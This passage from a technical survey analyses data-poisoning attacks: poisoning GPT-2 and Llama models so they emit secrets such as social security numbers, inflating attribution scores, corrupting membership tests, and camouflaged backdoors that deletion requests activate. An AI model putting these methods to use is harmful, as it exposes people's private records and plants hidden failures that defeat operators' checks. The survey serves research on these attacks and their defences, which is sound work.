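Membership inference reveals only one bit, whether an example was in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues also tried to recover a whole secret from a language model, without the attacker knowing the target in advance. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, into which they had inserted a passage followed by a random six-digit number. Given the passage, the attacker ranks all million possible numbers by how much more probability the poisoned model assigns them than shadow models do.

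A sentence has no label to falsify, so the poisons repeat the passage and follow it with a string of zeros. The model becomes confident in the zeros and gives every other continuation a very low probability. The owner's text is then the only one that pulls the other way. With 64 such insertions, about 0.3% of the data, the secret's typical rank improved from around 5,900th to around 1,700th. (These ranks are conversions of average scores that the paper gives in bits.)

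The median number of guesses needed to find a secret fell from 9,018 to 230 only when the attacker had a second power, the ability to choose the text that comes before the secret. The attacker chooses text whose continuation is hard for the model to predict, such as random tokens. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this by designing a form that users fill in, or by sending a message just before the victim types the secret. With both powers, the attacker found 42% of the secrets within 100 guesses, up from 10%.

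Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, object that developers curate their fine-tuning data and would probably remove mislabelled examples. Their attacker instead poisons a pre-trained model and offers it for download, and the victim fine-tunes it on unpoisoned private data. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the attacker first raises the loss on possible target images, so that fine-tuning lowers it again only for those in the private data. On the ImageNet photo collection, this raised the true-positive rate of membership inference from 19% to 50% at a 1% false-positive rate and barely changed accuracy after fine-tuning. For language models, lowering the loss worked better. The model has already memorised the targets when the victim downloads it, and fine-tuning reinforces those in the private data while the others fade. In a different paper with the same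 main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr tamper with the weights so that they store individual fine-tuning records, and membership inference is correct every time.

### Loss Landscape Poisoning

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) returns to secrets in text with a more ambitious goal, which is to make the model write out a number, such as a person's social security number, when someone prompts it with the words that precede the number. The paper presents this as leakage of a record the attacker has never seen. The *Truth Serum* attack on text already had that property, since its attacker knew the passage but not the number. The larger change is in how much the attack raises the secret's probability.

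The attack puts two opposing pressures on the loss. The victim's ordinary training lowers the loss on the true record, say "SSN number for Alice is" followed by nine digits. The attacker supplies decoys, which have the same words and other numbers, and arranges for training to raise the loss on them. In the most direct version, the attacker rewrites the training objective as

total loss = (loss on ordinary data) − α × (loss on decoys)

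where α sets the strength of the attack. Training on this objective teaches the model to treat the decoy numbers as very unlikely. A hundred decoys are a negligible part of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The attack can therefore work only if the model extends the lesson to numbers it has not seen, with the true one as the exception. The secret ends up as a narrow point of low loss among high-loss alternatives, which the authors call a sharp minimum.

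"Sharp" has two meanings here. The paper defines a secret's neighbours as strings that differ from it in a few digits, so a sharp minimum means that changing a digit raises the loss. But the paper's plot of the loss surface shows how the loss changes when the model's parameters change slightly in two random directions, which is closer to the curvature in the Hessian. The two kinds of sharpness need not occur together, since a model's loss could be much lower on one number than on all others and still change little when its parameters do.

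Al Mamun and colleagues tested three kinds of attacker access. In the first, the attacker can change the loss function but cannot see the private data. The researchers tested this on nine language models, from 82 million to 13 billion parameters, attacking 100 secrets at once. At most 1% of the secrets reached a probability above one half in clean training, compared with 99% to 100% after the attack.

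The second setting is federated learning, where several participants train on their own data and a server averages their updates. One malicious participant out of ten was enough to raise between 83% and 100% of the other participants' secrets above one half. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) also studies poisoning for membership inference in federated learning, and presents both an attack and a defence.

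In the third setting, the attacker can only contribute training examples, which the victim trains on normally. Ordinary training on a decoy would lower its loss, but the attacker wants to raise it. The attacker therefore starts each decoy with a short string of tokens, chosen so that an ordinary training step on the whole text changes the parameters in roughly the same way as a step that raises the loss on the decoy alone. On the smaller models this was weaker than the direct attack, but on the Llama models it was about as strong.

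| Model | Secrets above probability 0.5, clean training | Secrets above probability 0.5, poisoned data | Benchmark average, clean | Benchmark average, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82M) | 0% | 54% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 0% | 57% | 38.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-Neo (125M) | 0% | 60% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Pythia (160M) | 0% | 64% | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| OPT (250M) | 0% | 70% | 42.1% | 41.8% |
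| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 1% | 76% | 43.5% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0% | 100% | 49.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 100% | 61.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0% | 98% | 64.0% | 62.5% |

The paper's headline figure for language models in this setting is leakage of "up to 86%". That matches the share of secrets whose probability exceeded 0.3, averaged over the nine models, and is not a maximum of anything in these results. In three models that handle both images and text, the secrets were numbers on medical forms, and 83% to 90% of them exceeded a stricter probability threshold of 0.5.

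Leakage rises with model size in the table, but the models also differ in training data and method. The six smaller models were trained on Wikipedia text and synthetic personal data, with all their parameters updated. The Llama models were trained on question-and-answer data using LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

Average scores across six standard reasoning and reading benchmarks changed by at most two points in either direction. This is weak reassurance for the small models, because their scores had little room to fall. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, the six smaller models scored between 48% and 53% before any attack, about what guessing would give. None of the six benchmarks covers personal records, where a change in predictions would be most likely.

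Adding more poisons strengthens the attack only up to a point. In tests on a single secret with GPT-2 Small, clean training gave the true number a probability of about 0.003. Fifty poisons raised it to 0.09 and a hundred to 0.44, but 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack. Al Mamun and colleagues explain that too many poisons raise the loss on the neighbouring numbers so much that the ratio between the secret's loss and theirs leaves the range in which the attack succeeds. This explanation seems incomplete, because the secret would stand out more if only its neighbours' loss rose. The extra poisons presumably raise the secret's loss too. Chaudhari and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with images, where too many wrong copies outweigh the original.

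### How realistic is the access?

Al Mamun and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic to assume an attacker controls the loss function outside federated learning. In federated learning, each participant runs its own training and so controls its own loss function, but the server can inspect the updates. The researchers tried four existing defences on GPT-2 Small. Two let the malicious update through. A third caught it but also rejected several honest participants. The fourth, AlignIns, which checks the direction of each update against the others, removed the malicious participant every time and rejected nobody else.

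Data-only access is the more plausible case, but the attacker still needs a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's. This is easy to get if the victim fine-tunes a public model. According to the paper, the attacker must also know the format of the record, but in its examples the attacker knows more than that. The text decoys name Alice, and in the experiments on medical forms the attacker has the patient's form with only the secret missing.

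The attack also needs a lot of poison. At 100 poisoned texts per secret, an attack on 100 secrets takes 10,000 texts. The Llama models' ordinary training data had about 51,000 examples, so nearly one example in six would be poison. An attack on one secret takes only 100 texts, but each gives the same person a different social security number after a string of tokens that the attacker optimised without regard to meaning. A filter for conflicting facts about one person would have a good chance of finding them. *Truth Serum* needs far fewer insertions per target, but a check for identical images with different labels would catch its mislabelled duplicates.

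### Does more leakage mean more reliance?

These experiments measure leakage and do not compute influence values, and leakage can change for reasons other than a change in influence. LiRA works well when the gap between two distributions of confidence is wide compared with their spread, so an attack could help LiRA by narrowing the spread without widening the gap. *Forget to Flourish* (2024) reports that the method of Wen and colleagues makes models overfit non-members as well as members, so a low loss on a record after that attack does not necessarily come from the private data. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) studies poisoning meant to discredit membership tests.

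*Truth Serum* provides direct evidence that the gap itself widens. The confidences for the ship come from networks trained with and without that picture, with the same poisons in both groups. This is effectively a leave-one-out comparison, averaged over random choices of the remaining data. Including the picture changed the confidence by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point before the attack, but could change it by more than 20 points afterwards. Chaudhari and colleagues plot the same kind of comparison and find that, as more poisons are added, confidence falls faster in the models that never trained on the target. Both papers show such plots for only a handful of images, and they examine only predictions for the target or its near copies. It is an open question whether the model's predictions on other inputs also come to depend more on the target.

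Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether changing a model's prediction for a record is enough to change how much the model relies on it. They capped the loss of every example during training, which limits how much a badly predicted example can change the parameters. The poisons still lowered the model's confidence in the target's true label. But networks trained with the original were no longer clearly distinguishable from those trained without it, and using more than one poison per target made the membership test worse at low false-positive rates. So for the attack to work, the model must be wrong about the record, and training must also let the record change the parameters in proportion to its error. Differential privacy is therefore the natural defence, because it bounds the effect of each record.

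*Loss Landscape Poisoning* reports no models trained with the poisons but without the secret, so it contains no leave-one-out comparison. This matters much less if the digits are random and the decoys were drawn independently of them, because the model could not then learn the digits from anything else in the training data. A model that had never trained on the secret would give it a probability of around one in a billion. Almost all of the probability given to the true number, 0.44 with poisoning and 0.003 in clean training, must then come from the one record that contains it, so reliance on that record rose more than a hundredfold on that query.

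The argument depends on how the researchers chose the decoys. The paper describes the decoys in its experiments as random numbers, which would reveal nothing about the secret, but its formal definition says they are drawn from the secret's neighbourhood. If that neighbourhood is small, the decoys share most of the secret's digits. They would then reveal the secret themselves, and an attacker who didn't know it could not produce them. Training the same models on the same poisons without the secrets would show whether the decoys alone reveal them.

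## Can an attacker inflate the measured importance of data?

A privacy attacker wants a model to depend on someone else's record, whereas a data supplier may want it to depend, or seem to depend, on the supplier's own data, because attribution scores could come to determine who gets paid. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) suggest in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a group of hospitals might divide its money according to how much each site's records help with rare conditions, and that a marketplace might drop suppliers whose scores fall below a threshold. Auditors and courts might use related tests to settle whether a developer trained on a particular book. These are possibilities rather than documented practice, but each would give someone a reason to change the measurement.

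A data supplier's score can rise for legitimate reasons. If a supplier collects photographs of a rare animal and the model gets better at recognising it, the supplier has earned the higher score. Inflation is manipulation if the score rises but the contribution it is meant to measure does not. It can also be manipulation if the contribution is real but breaks the terms of the deal, for instance if a hospital is paid for patient records and supplies the output of an image generator instead. Retraining can settle the first kind of case by showing whether the model's reliance on the data changed or only the score. The second kind also depends on what the buyer agreed to pay for.

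### Faint noise that raises a payment

Much of the later work starts from *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which considers a developer who periodically retrains a model on old data plus new contributions. For each validation example, the developer pays a fixed amount for each of the 100 training examples with the highest attribution scores. In most of the image experiments, the attacker supplies 100 of the 11,000 training images. These must be real images with only slight changes, and they keep their correct labels.

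In the first of the two methods, the Shadow Attack, the attacker needs to know the training algorithm and the kind of data the developer uses, but not the actual data set or model. The attacker trains 50 shadow models on similar data, then adjusts the images' pixels to raise their average attribution score on those models. To save computation, the attacker uses a simple score, the dot product of two gradients. The attack works even though the developer uses a more elaborate score.

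The Outlier Attack needs only the ability to query the developer's previous model. The attacker adds faint noise to each image until the model becomes less confident in the correct label, which is the usual way to make an adversarial example. Influence grows with the model's error, so examples that the model predicts badly tend to get high influence scores. Wrong labels would also produce large errors, but mislabeled images tend to harm the model's predictions and are easier for the developer to spot.

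The attacker raises the error on the old model, but the payment depends on a new model trained on the noisy images. Wang and colleagues prove that changing one of n examples shifts the influence values by an amount of order 1/n, so an image that scores highly on the old model should also score highly on the new one. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Neural networks do not meet this condition, and a flexible network might fit the noisy image so well that the error on that image disappears.

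The attacks nevertheless worked on neural networks. In the main experiments, the Shadow Attack multiplied the attacker's share of the payments by 2.06 to 4.56, and the Outlier Attack multiplied it by 1.85 to 6.43. The largest gain came from the Outlier Attack on a logistic regression for handwritten digits, where the share rose from 1.0% to 6.3%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, either attack raised it from just under 1% to about 2%. In a larger test with 60,000 images, the Shadow Attack raised the share twentyfold, from 0.09% to 1.8%. Random noise of the same size had little effect. Paying only for validation examples that the model classified correctly did not stop either attack.

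The experiments establish that the attacks raised the payment, but it is less clear how much the model's actual reliance on the noisy images rose. The attacks also raised Data Shapley scores, which average the effect of adding an example over many subsets of the training data. Those scores are defined by retraining, so the increase may reflect a real change in reliance. But Wang and colleagues did not retrain without the noisy images and compare the predictions, or report test accuracy. Without those measurements, it is unclear what the developer received for the higher payment. The noise might even have had some value, because training on adversarial examples can make a model more robust.

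### A synthetic batch for the missing classes

In federated learning the server sees only the participants' updates and not their data, so a score for a participant, or client, has to come from the updates. The main score that Gao and colleagues attack is the federated Shapley value. It starts from the gain in accuracy, or another measure of utility U, when an update g is applied to the shared model wₜ in round t:

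Δₜ(g) = U(wₜ + g) − U(wₜ)

The gain depends on which other clients have already contributed, so the score averages it over the different orders in which clients could join, then adds up these averages across rounds.

In the experiments, ten clients train an image classifier together. Each has about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The attacker is the client with the lowest score in an honest run. It has a decoder, a pre-trained network that turns a short list of numbers into images of the same general kind as the training data. In each round it adjusts those numbers by gradient descent to meet three aims with equal weight:

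- training on the synthetic images should move the model in roughly the same direction as honest training;
- their gradient should be about as large as an honest one;
- the current model should recognise them as members of their assigned classes, which the attacker picks from those that are rare or missing in its own data.

The attacker then trains on its real images and the synthetic batch together and sends the resulting update to the server, as any other client would. The synthetic images don't need to look realistic because the server receives only the update.

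Gao and colleagues tested the attack on the image collections CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with three networks each. The scores below are shares of the total credit, so an equal split would give each client 10%. Without the attack, the attacker ranked last in all nine setups.

| Data and network | Attacker's share, honest | Attacker's share, attack | Rank after attack | Model accuracy, honest | Model accuracy, attack |
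|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.5% | 16.8% | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 6 | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.0% | 11.6% | 4 | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| FashionMNIST, WRN-28-10 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 7 | 64.5% | 60.1% |
| FashionMNIST, VGG16 | 0.0% | 10.7% | 5 | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 6 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
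| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 7 | 75.7% | 77.7% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 6 | 83.5% | 81.1% |

The researchers rescale the scores by subtracting the lowest score from all of them, so a share of zero means that the client ranked last, not that its data were worthless. By that rule, the 5.5% in the first row should also be zero. The attack moved the client up the ranking every time, but into the top half in only three setups. Clients that already ranked highly had much less to gain.

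The attack also raised the attacker's share and rank under a leave-one-out score, which compares the shared model with and without a client. Results for this score are reported for only one setup, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The Shadow and Outlier Attacks did less well when adapted to federated learning. In one comparison, a client that started in last place rose to fourth with the synthetic batch, sixth with the Shadow Attack and eighth with the Outlier Attack.

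### Did the attacker earn the credit?

Gao and colleagues describe the attack as preserving accuracy, but the changes in the table range from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 7.1. These changes help show whether the attacker deserved the extra credit, because the honest run includes the same client with the same real images, so the difference in accuracy estimates the synthetic batch's effect on the model. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, accuracy rose by 7.1 points. The decoder had learned from other images of the same kind, and the attacker may have passed on some knowledge that the model lacked. If the clients had agreed to pay for accuracy, the attacker would have a fair claim to the money. On FashionMNIST with the same network, accuracy fell by 4.4 points while the attacker's share rose from zero to 8.9%, which is much harder to defend. But the table gives one accuracy figure per setup and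 no spread, so some of these differences may be chance.

A Shapley score can also rise when the final model doesn't improve. Suppose that a model recognises lorries as long as at least one client supplies pictures of them, and that three clients do. Whichever of the three joins first gets the credit, so averaged over all orders each receives a third. If an attacker adds synthetic lorries that work just as well, each of the four receives a quarter. The model is no better at recognising lorries, but the attacker has taken a twelfth of the total credit from each of the others. An honest client who supplied real photographs would have received the same quarter, so the score is working as designed, and any complaint against the attacker has to rest on where the pictures came from. A leave-one-out score would give zero to all four, because the model can do without any one of them.

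A simpler baseline gives better evidence that the score can rise without new information. The client turned its update towards the reference direction and rescaled it to a normal length, without creating any images. This moved a last-placed client up to seventh, with 10.5% of the credit, compared with fourth place and 16.3% for the full attack. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from pointing the update in the direction training was already going.

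Gao and colleagues tried only one defence, geometry-based trimming, which discards updates that lie far from the rest. Averaged over the training rounds, its precision and recall at finding the attacker were at most 2%, whereas picking one of the ten clients at random would achieve 10%. The attacker's update was evidently closer to the middle of the group than many honest ones, which is what the attack was designed to achieve.

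It is unclear how much the attacker knew. Under the threat model, the attacker never sees the other clients' updates and estimates the honest direction from the last change in the shared model. But the algorithm, as described, uses the median of the honest updates as its reference and projects the attacker's update back towards them if it strays. If the experiments ran that way, the attacker had information that a real client would lack, and it is less surprising that a filter for stray updates failed.

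### Same data, altered model

The person who computes the scores may also be dishonest. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, consider a model trainer who secretly works with one of the data suppliers. The trainer leaves the data unchanged and applies the influence formula correctly, but chooses the model's weights to produce the desired ranking. The paper appeared at a conference in 2026 as *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*; the results below are from the 2024 version.

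The trainer could report false scores, but an auditor who has the model could catch this because influence values depend linearly on the gradient of the test loss. Once the auditor has scores for as many test examples with linearly independent gradients as the model has parameters, they can calculate the scores for any other test example, and invented scores will almost certainly not match. The check does not catch a trainer who manipulates the model itself and then reports its scores accurately.

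The models in the experiments are linear classifiers that use features from a pre-trained image network. Starting near the honest weights, the trainer uses gradient descent to raise the target's influence and lower the average influence of the examples ranked above it. Yadav and colleagues attacked 50 randomly chosen targets, one at a time, on each of three image collections, and counted how often they could make the target the most influential example in the training set. On pictures of cats and dogs, they succeeded for 94% of targets, and accuracy fell by 5.4 points. When they limited the accuracy loss to 3 points, they succeeded for 88% of targets on cats and dogs, 74% on Caltech-101 and 64% on CIFAR-10.

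For comparison, they trained models with a very large weight on the target's loss, which should make the model depend more on the target. This moved some targets up the ranking, but never to first place. It brought every target among the cats and dogs into the top 300, but accuracy fell by 87 points. When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 3 points, only 10% of those targets reached the top 300, compared with 88% for the attack. The attack changes the score but not the data, so retraining honestly with and without the target would give the same leave-one-out effect as before.

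An even simpler attack multiplies all the weights of a logistic regression by a positive constant. The predicted labels stay the same because the sign of the model's output does not change, but the error terms in the influence formula do change. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 73% on one example and 27% on another. The errors are 0.27 and 0.73, so if the inputs are the same size, the second example's loss gradient is 2.7 times as large as the first's. Tripling the weights changes the probabilities to 95% and 5%, which makes the second gradient 20 times as large as the first. The change is visible in the model's confidence but not in its accuracy.

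Yadav and colleagues used this scaling attack on a procedure meant to make models fairer. The procedure computes influence values on a base model, uses them to weight each training example, and trains a second model on the reweighted data. The researchers measured fairness by the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in the rate of favourable predictions. Scaling the base model's weights changed this gap in the second model by up to 16% but left that model's accuracy about the same. In this case the false scores did change what a model relied on, because the second model trained with different weights on its examples.

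The trainer cannot move some examples into the top k by influence, whatever model weights it chooses. Yadav and colleagues prove this for logistic regression with a small construction. They use a single test example and a training set that contains an exact copy of it and another example with the same label but the opposite input. For any model weights, upweighting the copy lowers the test loss, and upweighting the opposite example raises it. The signs of the two influence values are therefore fixed, and no choice of model weights can reverse their order. If the training set contains k copies of the higher-ranked example, the other can never enter the top k.

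In the proof, the example that can never rise is an exact copy of the test example, which one would expect to be the most valuable. This happens because the paper ranks examples from the most positive influence value down, but a positive value in its printed formula means that the example raises the test loss. A payment scheme that followed the formula literally would pay most for the most harmful data. If the order is reversed, the two examples swap roles and the theorem still holds. The theorem shows that some data sets contain an example that can never rise, but not that such data sets are common. The attacks that failed in the experiments may have failed only because the search for the right weights was imperfect.

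Yadav and colleagues suggest two defences, a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure and a check that the model is at a minimum of its training loss. The check takes little computation for a logistic regression. The regression's regularised loss has only one minimum, so scaled or adjusted weights would leave a gradient that is clearly not zero. The check would be much less useful for a deep network, because honest training rarely reaches a minimum.

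### Making a membership test give the wrong answer

A copyright dispute may depend on whether a text was in the training set at all. PoisonM, the attack in *What Really is a Member?*, makes membership tests give the wrong answer about texts the attacker chooses. An author might use it to make a test falsely suggest that a developer had trained on a novel. Someone else might use it to discredit a developer's true claim to have included data on a minority group.

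Membership in the training data is hard to define for text, since a model can learn a passage from a paraphrase or a long quotation. Some researchers therefore count a text as a member if the training data contain a close neighbour, such as a text that shares a run of seven tokens with it or has a similar meaning. The PoisonM attack exploits cases where this rule doesn't match what the model learns. An attacker can make an absent text look present by taking a genuine neighbour and replacing its tokens one by one until it no longer counts as a neighbour, while keeping the activations it produces in the model close to those produced by the absent text. To make a present text look absent, the attacker replaces a real neighbour with an unrelated text edited just enough to qualify as one.

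The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, a family of public language models, on 100,000 ordinary texts plus 500 targets, with one poison for each member and ten for each non-member. They measured how often each test scored a random member higher than a random non-member; a useless test would do so 50% of the time. With the seven-token rule and a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the best test fell from 65% to 9% on one of two collections of target texts, so it usually scored non-members higher than members. The attack had less effect on some other tests and with some other rules, and in one case the result fell only from 54% to 50%. Even without poisoning, the best result in these comparisons was only about 65%.

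Combining evidence from many texts did not solve the problem. Dataset inference pools several membership tests and returns a p-value, which should be small if the developer trained on those texts. Under the seven-token rule, poisoning raised the p-value for members from 0.007 to 0.999 and lowered it for non-members from 0.952 to below 0.001.

The paper also proves a trade-off between accuracy on clean data and robustness to this attack. Let A be the gap between the average scores of members and non-members on clean data, and A′ the same gap after poisoning. Then

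A + A′ ≤ δ

where δ measures how far the poisons fall short of imitating the texts they replace. Suppose members score 7 on average and non-members 4, so that A is 3. If the poisons imitate perfectly, δ is zero, and the gap after poisoning is −3 or lower. If δ is 1, the gap is at most −2. A test that separates clean members from non-members more sharply therefore gives larger errors under a good attack.

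The bound limits a test only when good poisons exist, and it assumes that the attacker can replace all of the target's neighbours in the training data. Under exact matching, a text's only neighbour is itself. The attacker then has nothing to substitute for a true member, and can only make absent texts look present.

PoisonM changes what the model learns, so the altered scores may be accurate measurements of reliance. A model that trains on a near-copy of a novel learns something about the novel, and would presumably lose it if retrained without the near-copy. Likewise, a text that shares only seven tokens with the target teaches the model little about the target, so a low score is appropriate. The mistake is to treat the score as proof that a text does or doesn't meet the agreed definition of membership. The paper does not test this reading by retraining without the poisons. All of its experiments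 also use fine-tuning, so they don't show how many poisons an attacker would need against a model's much larger pre-training data.

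## Which attacks show only when data are deleted or inputs are disturbed?

An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves normally until, for example, some training records are deleted or a little noise is added to a photograph. Until then, tests of the finished model may find nothing wrong, even if they include the exact input the attacker is targeting.

### Deletion and the error budget

Data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their personal data erased. A model trained on a record may still depend on it after the record is deleted from the database. Draft guidance from Britain's data regulator and a 2021 settlement between a photo-storage company and the US Federal Trade Commission suggest that the duty to erase may extend to the model.

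Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it resembles one that never trained on the deleted records. Retraining from scratch does this exactly, but it is an expensive way to handle a single request. Certified removal is a cheaper kind of unlearning that comes with a statistical guarantee. For every set T of possible models, it requires

P(updated model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

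and the same with the two models swapped. If ε is 1, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from the small allowance δ. Someone who inspects the model therefore can't tell with much confidence whether the operator really retrained it.

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) attacks a certified removal method for linear models (Guo et al., 2020). To delete a record, the method shifts the parameters by the amount that the influence function predicts. This prediction is slightly wrong, so the new parameters do not quite minimize the loss on the remaining data, and a small gradient is left over. To mask this error, the method adds a random term of strength σ to the loss during training. The removal guarantee holds as long as the leftover gradient is small compared with σ.

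The method therefore keeps an error budget. It tracks an upper limit on the leftover gradient, and each deletion adds

γ × ‖X‖ × ‖Δθ‖ × ‖XΔθ‖

to the running total. Here Δθ is the shift in the parameters, X holds the inputs of the remaining examples, and γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change. When the total exceeds σε/√(2 ln(3/2δ)), the method retrains from scratch and the count starts again at zero. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the usual settings in the experiments, the budget is about 2.3. Since Δθ appears twice in the product, a record whose deletion moves the parameters twice as far uses up four times as much of the budget.

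### Making deletion slow

The attacker in *Hard to Forget* contributes records through ordinary accounts and later asks for their deletion, one at a time, to force retraining as often as possible. The attacker starts with genuine records, keeps the labels, and adjusts the features by gradient descent so that deleting the records would move the model's parameters further. In most of the image experiments, the total change to an image was no larger than switching 39 of its 784 pixels from black to white. The attack thus makes the model rely more on the attacker's own records, which a data supplier might also do to inflate a payment.

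Marchant and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression models, with poisoned examples making up less than 1% of the training data. They mainly measured how many deletion requests the method could handle before it first had to retrain.

| Data | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attack | Requests before retraining, clean | Requests before retraining, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 86.7% | 86.7% | 72 | 19 |
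| Handwritten digits, 3 or 8 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 132 | 8 |
| Pictures of clothing | 75.6% | 75.6% | 119 | 39 |
| Motion-sensor readings | 83.8% | 83.6% | 42 | 9 |

In a longer test on the 3s and 8s, with 500 deletions, the share of requests that triggered retraining rose from 0.66% to 7.7%, and accuracy before the deletions was 0.8 points lower. Guo and colleagues reported that retraining takes about a thousand times as long as a fast update. At that ratio, the average time per deletion rises from about 8 times that of a fast update to about 78 times.

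The attack needs more than a large error on each record. When the attacker maximised only the gradient of the records' loss and ignored the Hessian, the method handled 19 deletion requests before retraining, compared with 8 under the full attack. The attacker doesn't need the real training data, because poisons made with similar data worked about as well.

The operator can make the model less sensitive to every record by regularising it more strongly. On the 3s and 8s, a tenfold increase in regularisation allowed 512 poisoned requests before retraining, but accuracy fell from 95% to about 92%. The operator can also use an unlearning method whose running time doesn't depend on the data. Such methods exist for linear regression, where the update is exact. For deep networks, Marchant and colleagues warn that the same poisons might prevent a fixed-time method from erasing data properly.

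A dry run would reveal the slow-down attack before any deletion request arrives. The operator computes how much of the budget each record's deletion would use, which takes roughly one fast update per record. If retraining takes a thousand times as long as a fast update, checking 10,000 records takes about as long as retraining ten times. Marchant and colleagues discuss filtering out records with a large influence, but they don't test it, and they point out that some clean examples have a large influence too. A filter would therefore reject records from some honest people with unusual data. The operator could instead accept the records and group deletions that use a lot of the budget, so that one retraining covers several requests, as far as legal deadlines allow.

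### Camouflaged poisoning

A deletion request can also trigger an attack on the model's predictions. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which the attacker contributes two groups of correctly labeled pictures with faint noise added. On its own, the poison group would make the model misclassify one target image. The camouflage group offsets the poison, much as (2,9) and (2,−1) cancelled each other's effect on the least-squares line, so the model still labels the target correctly. The attacker later asks the operator to delete the camouflage, and the retrained model misclassifies the target.

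This lets the attacker choose when the attack takes effect. Di and colleagues give the example of a social network that filters out unsafe images. An attacker could make the filter pass a damaging picture of a politician just before an election.

Suppose the target is a picture of a deer and the attacker wants the model to call it a bird. The poisons are pictures of birds, with noise adjusted so that a training step on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as a step on the target labeled "bird". The camouflage is other pictures of deer, with noise adjusted so that a training step on them imitates a step on the target labeled "deer". The attacker matches these directions at one set of trained parameters, so the match may not hold throughout the victim's training.

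For some losses, the attacker can make the cancellation exact. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the loss on an example is −y·f(x), the attacker can add a copy of each poison with the opposite label. Their losses, −y·f(x) and +y·f(x), sum to zero whatever the parameters are. Unlike the least-squares pair, these two examples add no curvature, so training gives exactly the same model as clean data would. But every poisoned picture then appears twice with contradictory labels, and an operator can easily search for such pairs.

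The main experiments used gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with about 300 poisons and 300 camouflage images among 50,000 training images. Di and colleagues ran five trials per network, each with a different target.

| Network | Trials in which the poison alone worked | Trials in which the camouflage also hid it | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poison and camouflage | Accuracy, camouflage deleted |
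|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 85.0% | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 87.7% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 82.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 82.5% | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 81.0% | 84.6% | 81.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 82.8% | 85.5% | 83.3% |

The whole attack worked in 14 of the 30 trials. Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is dangerous, because an attacker can test versions privately and submit only one that works. They calculate that ten attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, give about a 90% chance of at least one success. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but each trial had its own target as well as its own random noise, so some targets may be hard to attack however often the attacker tries.

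The attack was less well hidden on larger images. On two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, the attacker altered about 13% of the training set, and accuracy varied by up to seven points. In most of the experiments, Di and colleagues retrained the model from scratch after the deletion. They also tried one approximate method, Amnesiac Unlearning, which subtracts the parameter updates from every batch that contained a deleted image. With this method, the attack worked in two of five trials, but the models' accuracy was only 72% to 77%, compared with 91% for the clean model, so an operator would have had good reason to investigate.

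### Backdoors that a deletion activates

Later attacks apply the same idea to backdoors, so that the attacker can cause errors on any input that carries a trigger. Di and colleagues assume the attacker knows the victim's architecture and can compute gradients on a trained model, but the attacker in *ReVeil* (2025) makes both the poison and the camouflage without access to the operator's model.

*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two restrictions that make the attack harder to spot. Every image keeps its correct label, and the attacker may request deletion only of images they supplied. The trigger is a faint pattern that a neural network generates separately for each image. About 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are poisons, which carry the trigger and belong to the class the attacker wants the model to predict. Another 1,500 are camouflage,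 which come from other classes and carry the trigger plus a second layer of noise. They teach the model not to associate the trigger with the attacker's class.

The attacker then requested the deletion of 250 camouflage images. SISA, an unlearning method, splits the data into shards and retrains only the affected ones. With SISA, the trigger's success rate rose from 9% to 89%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.4% to 90.8%. First-Order unlearning adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the deleted images. With this method, the success rate rose from 13% to 88%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 83%. Zhao and colleagues report that deleting the same number of clean images lowers accuracy by a comparable amount, so the fall would not identify the attack, but it might stop an operator from deploying the updated model.

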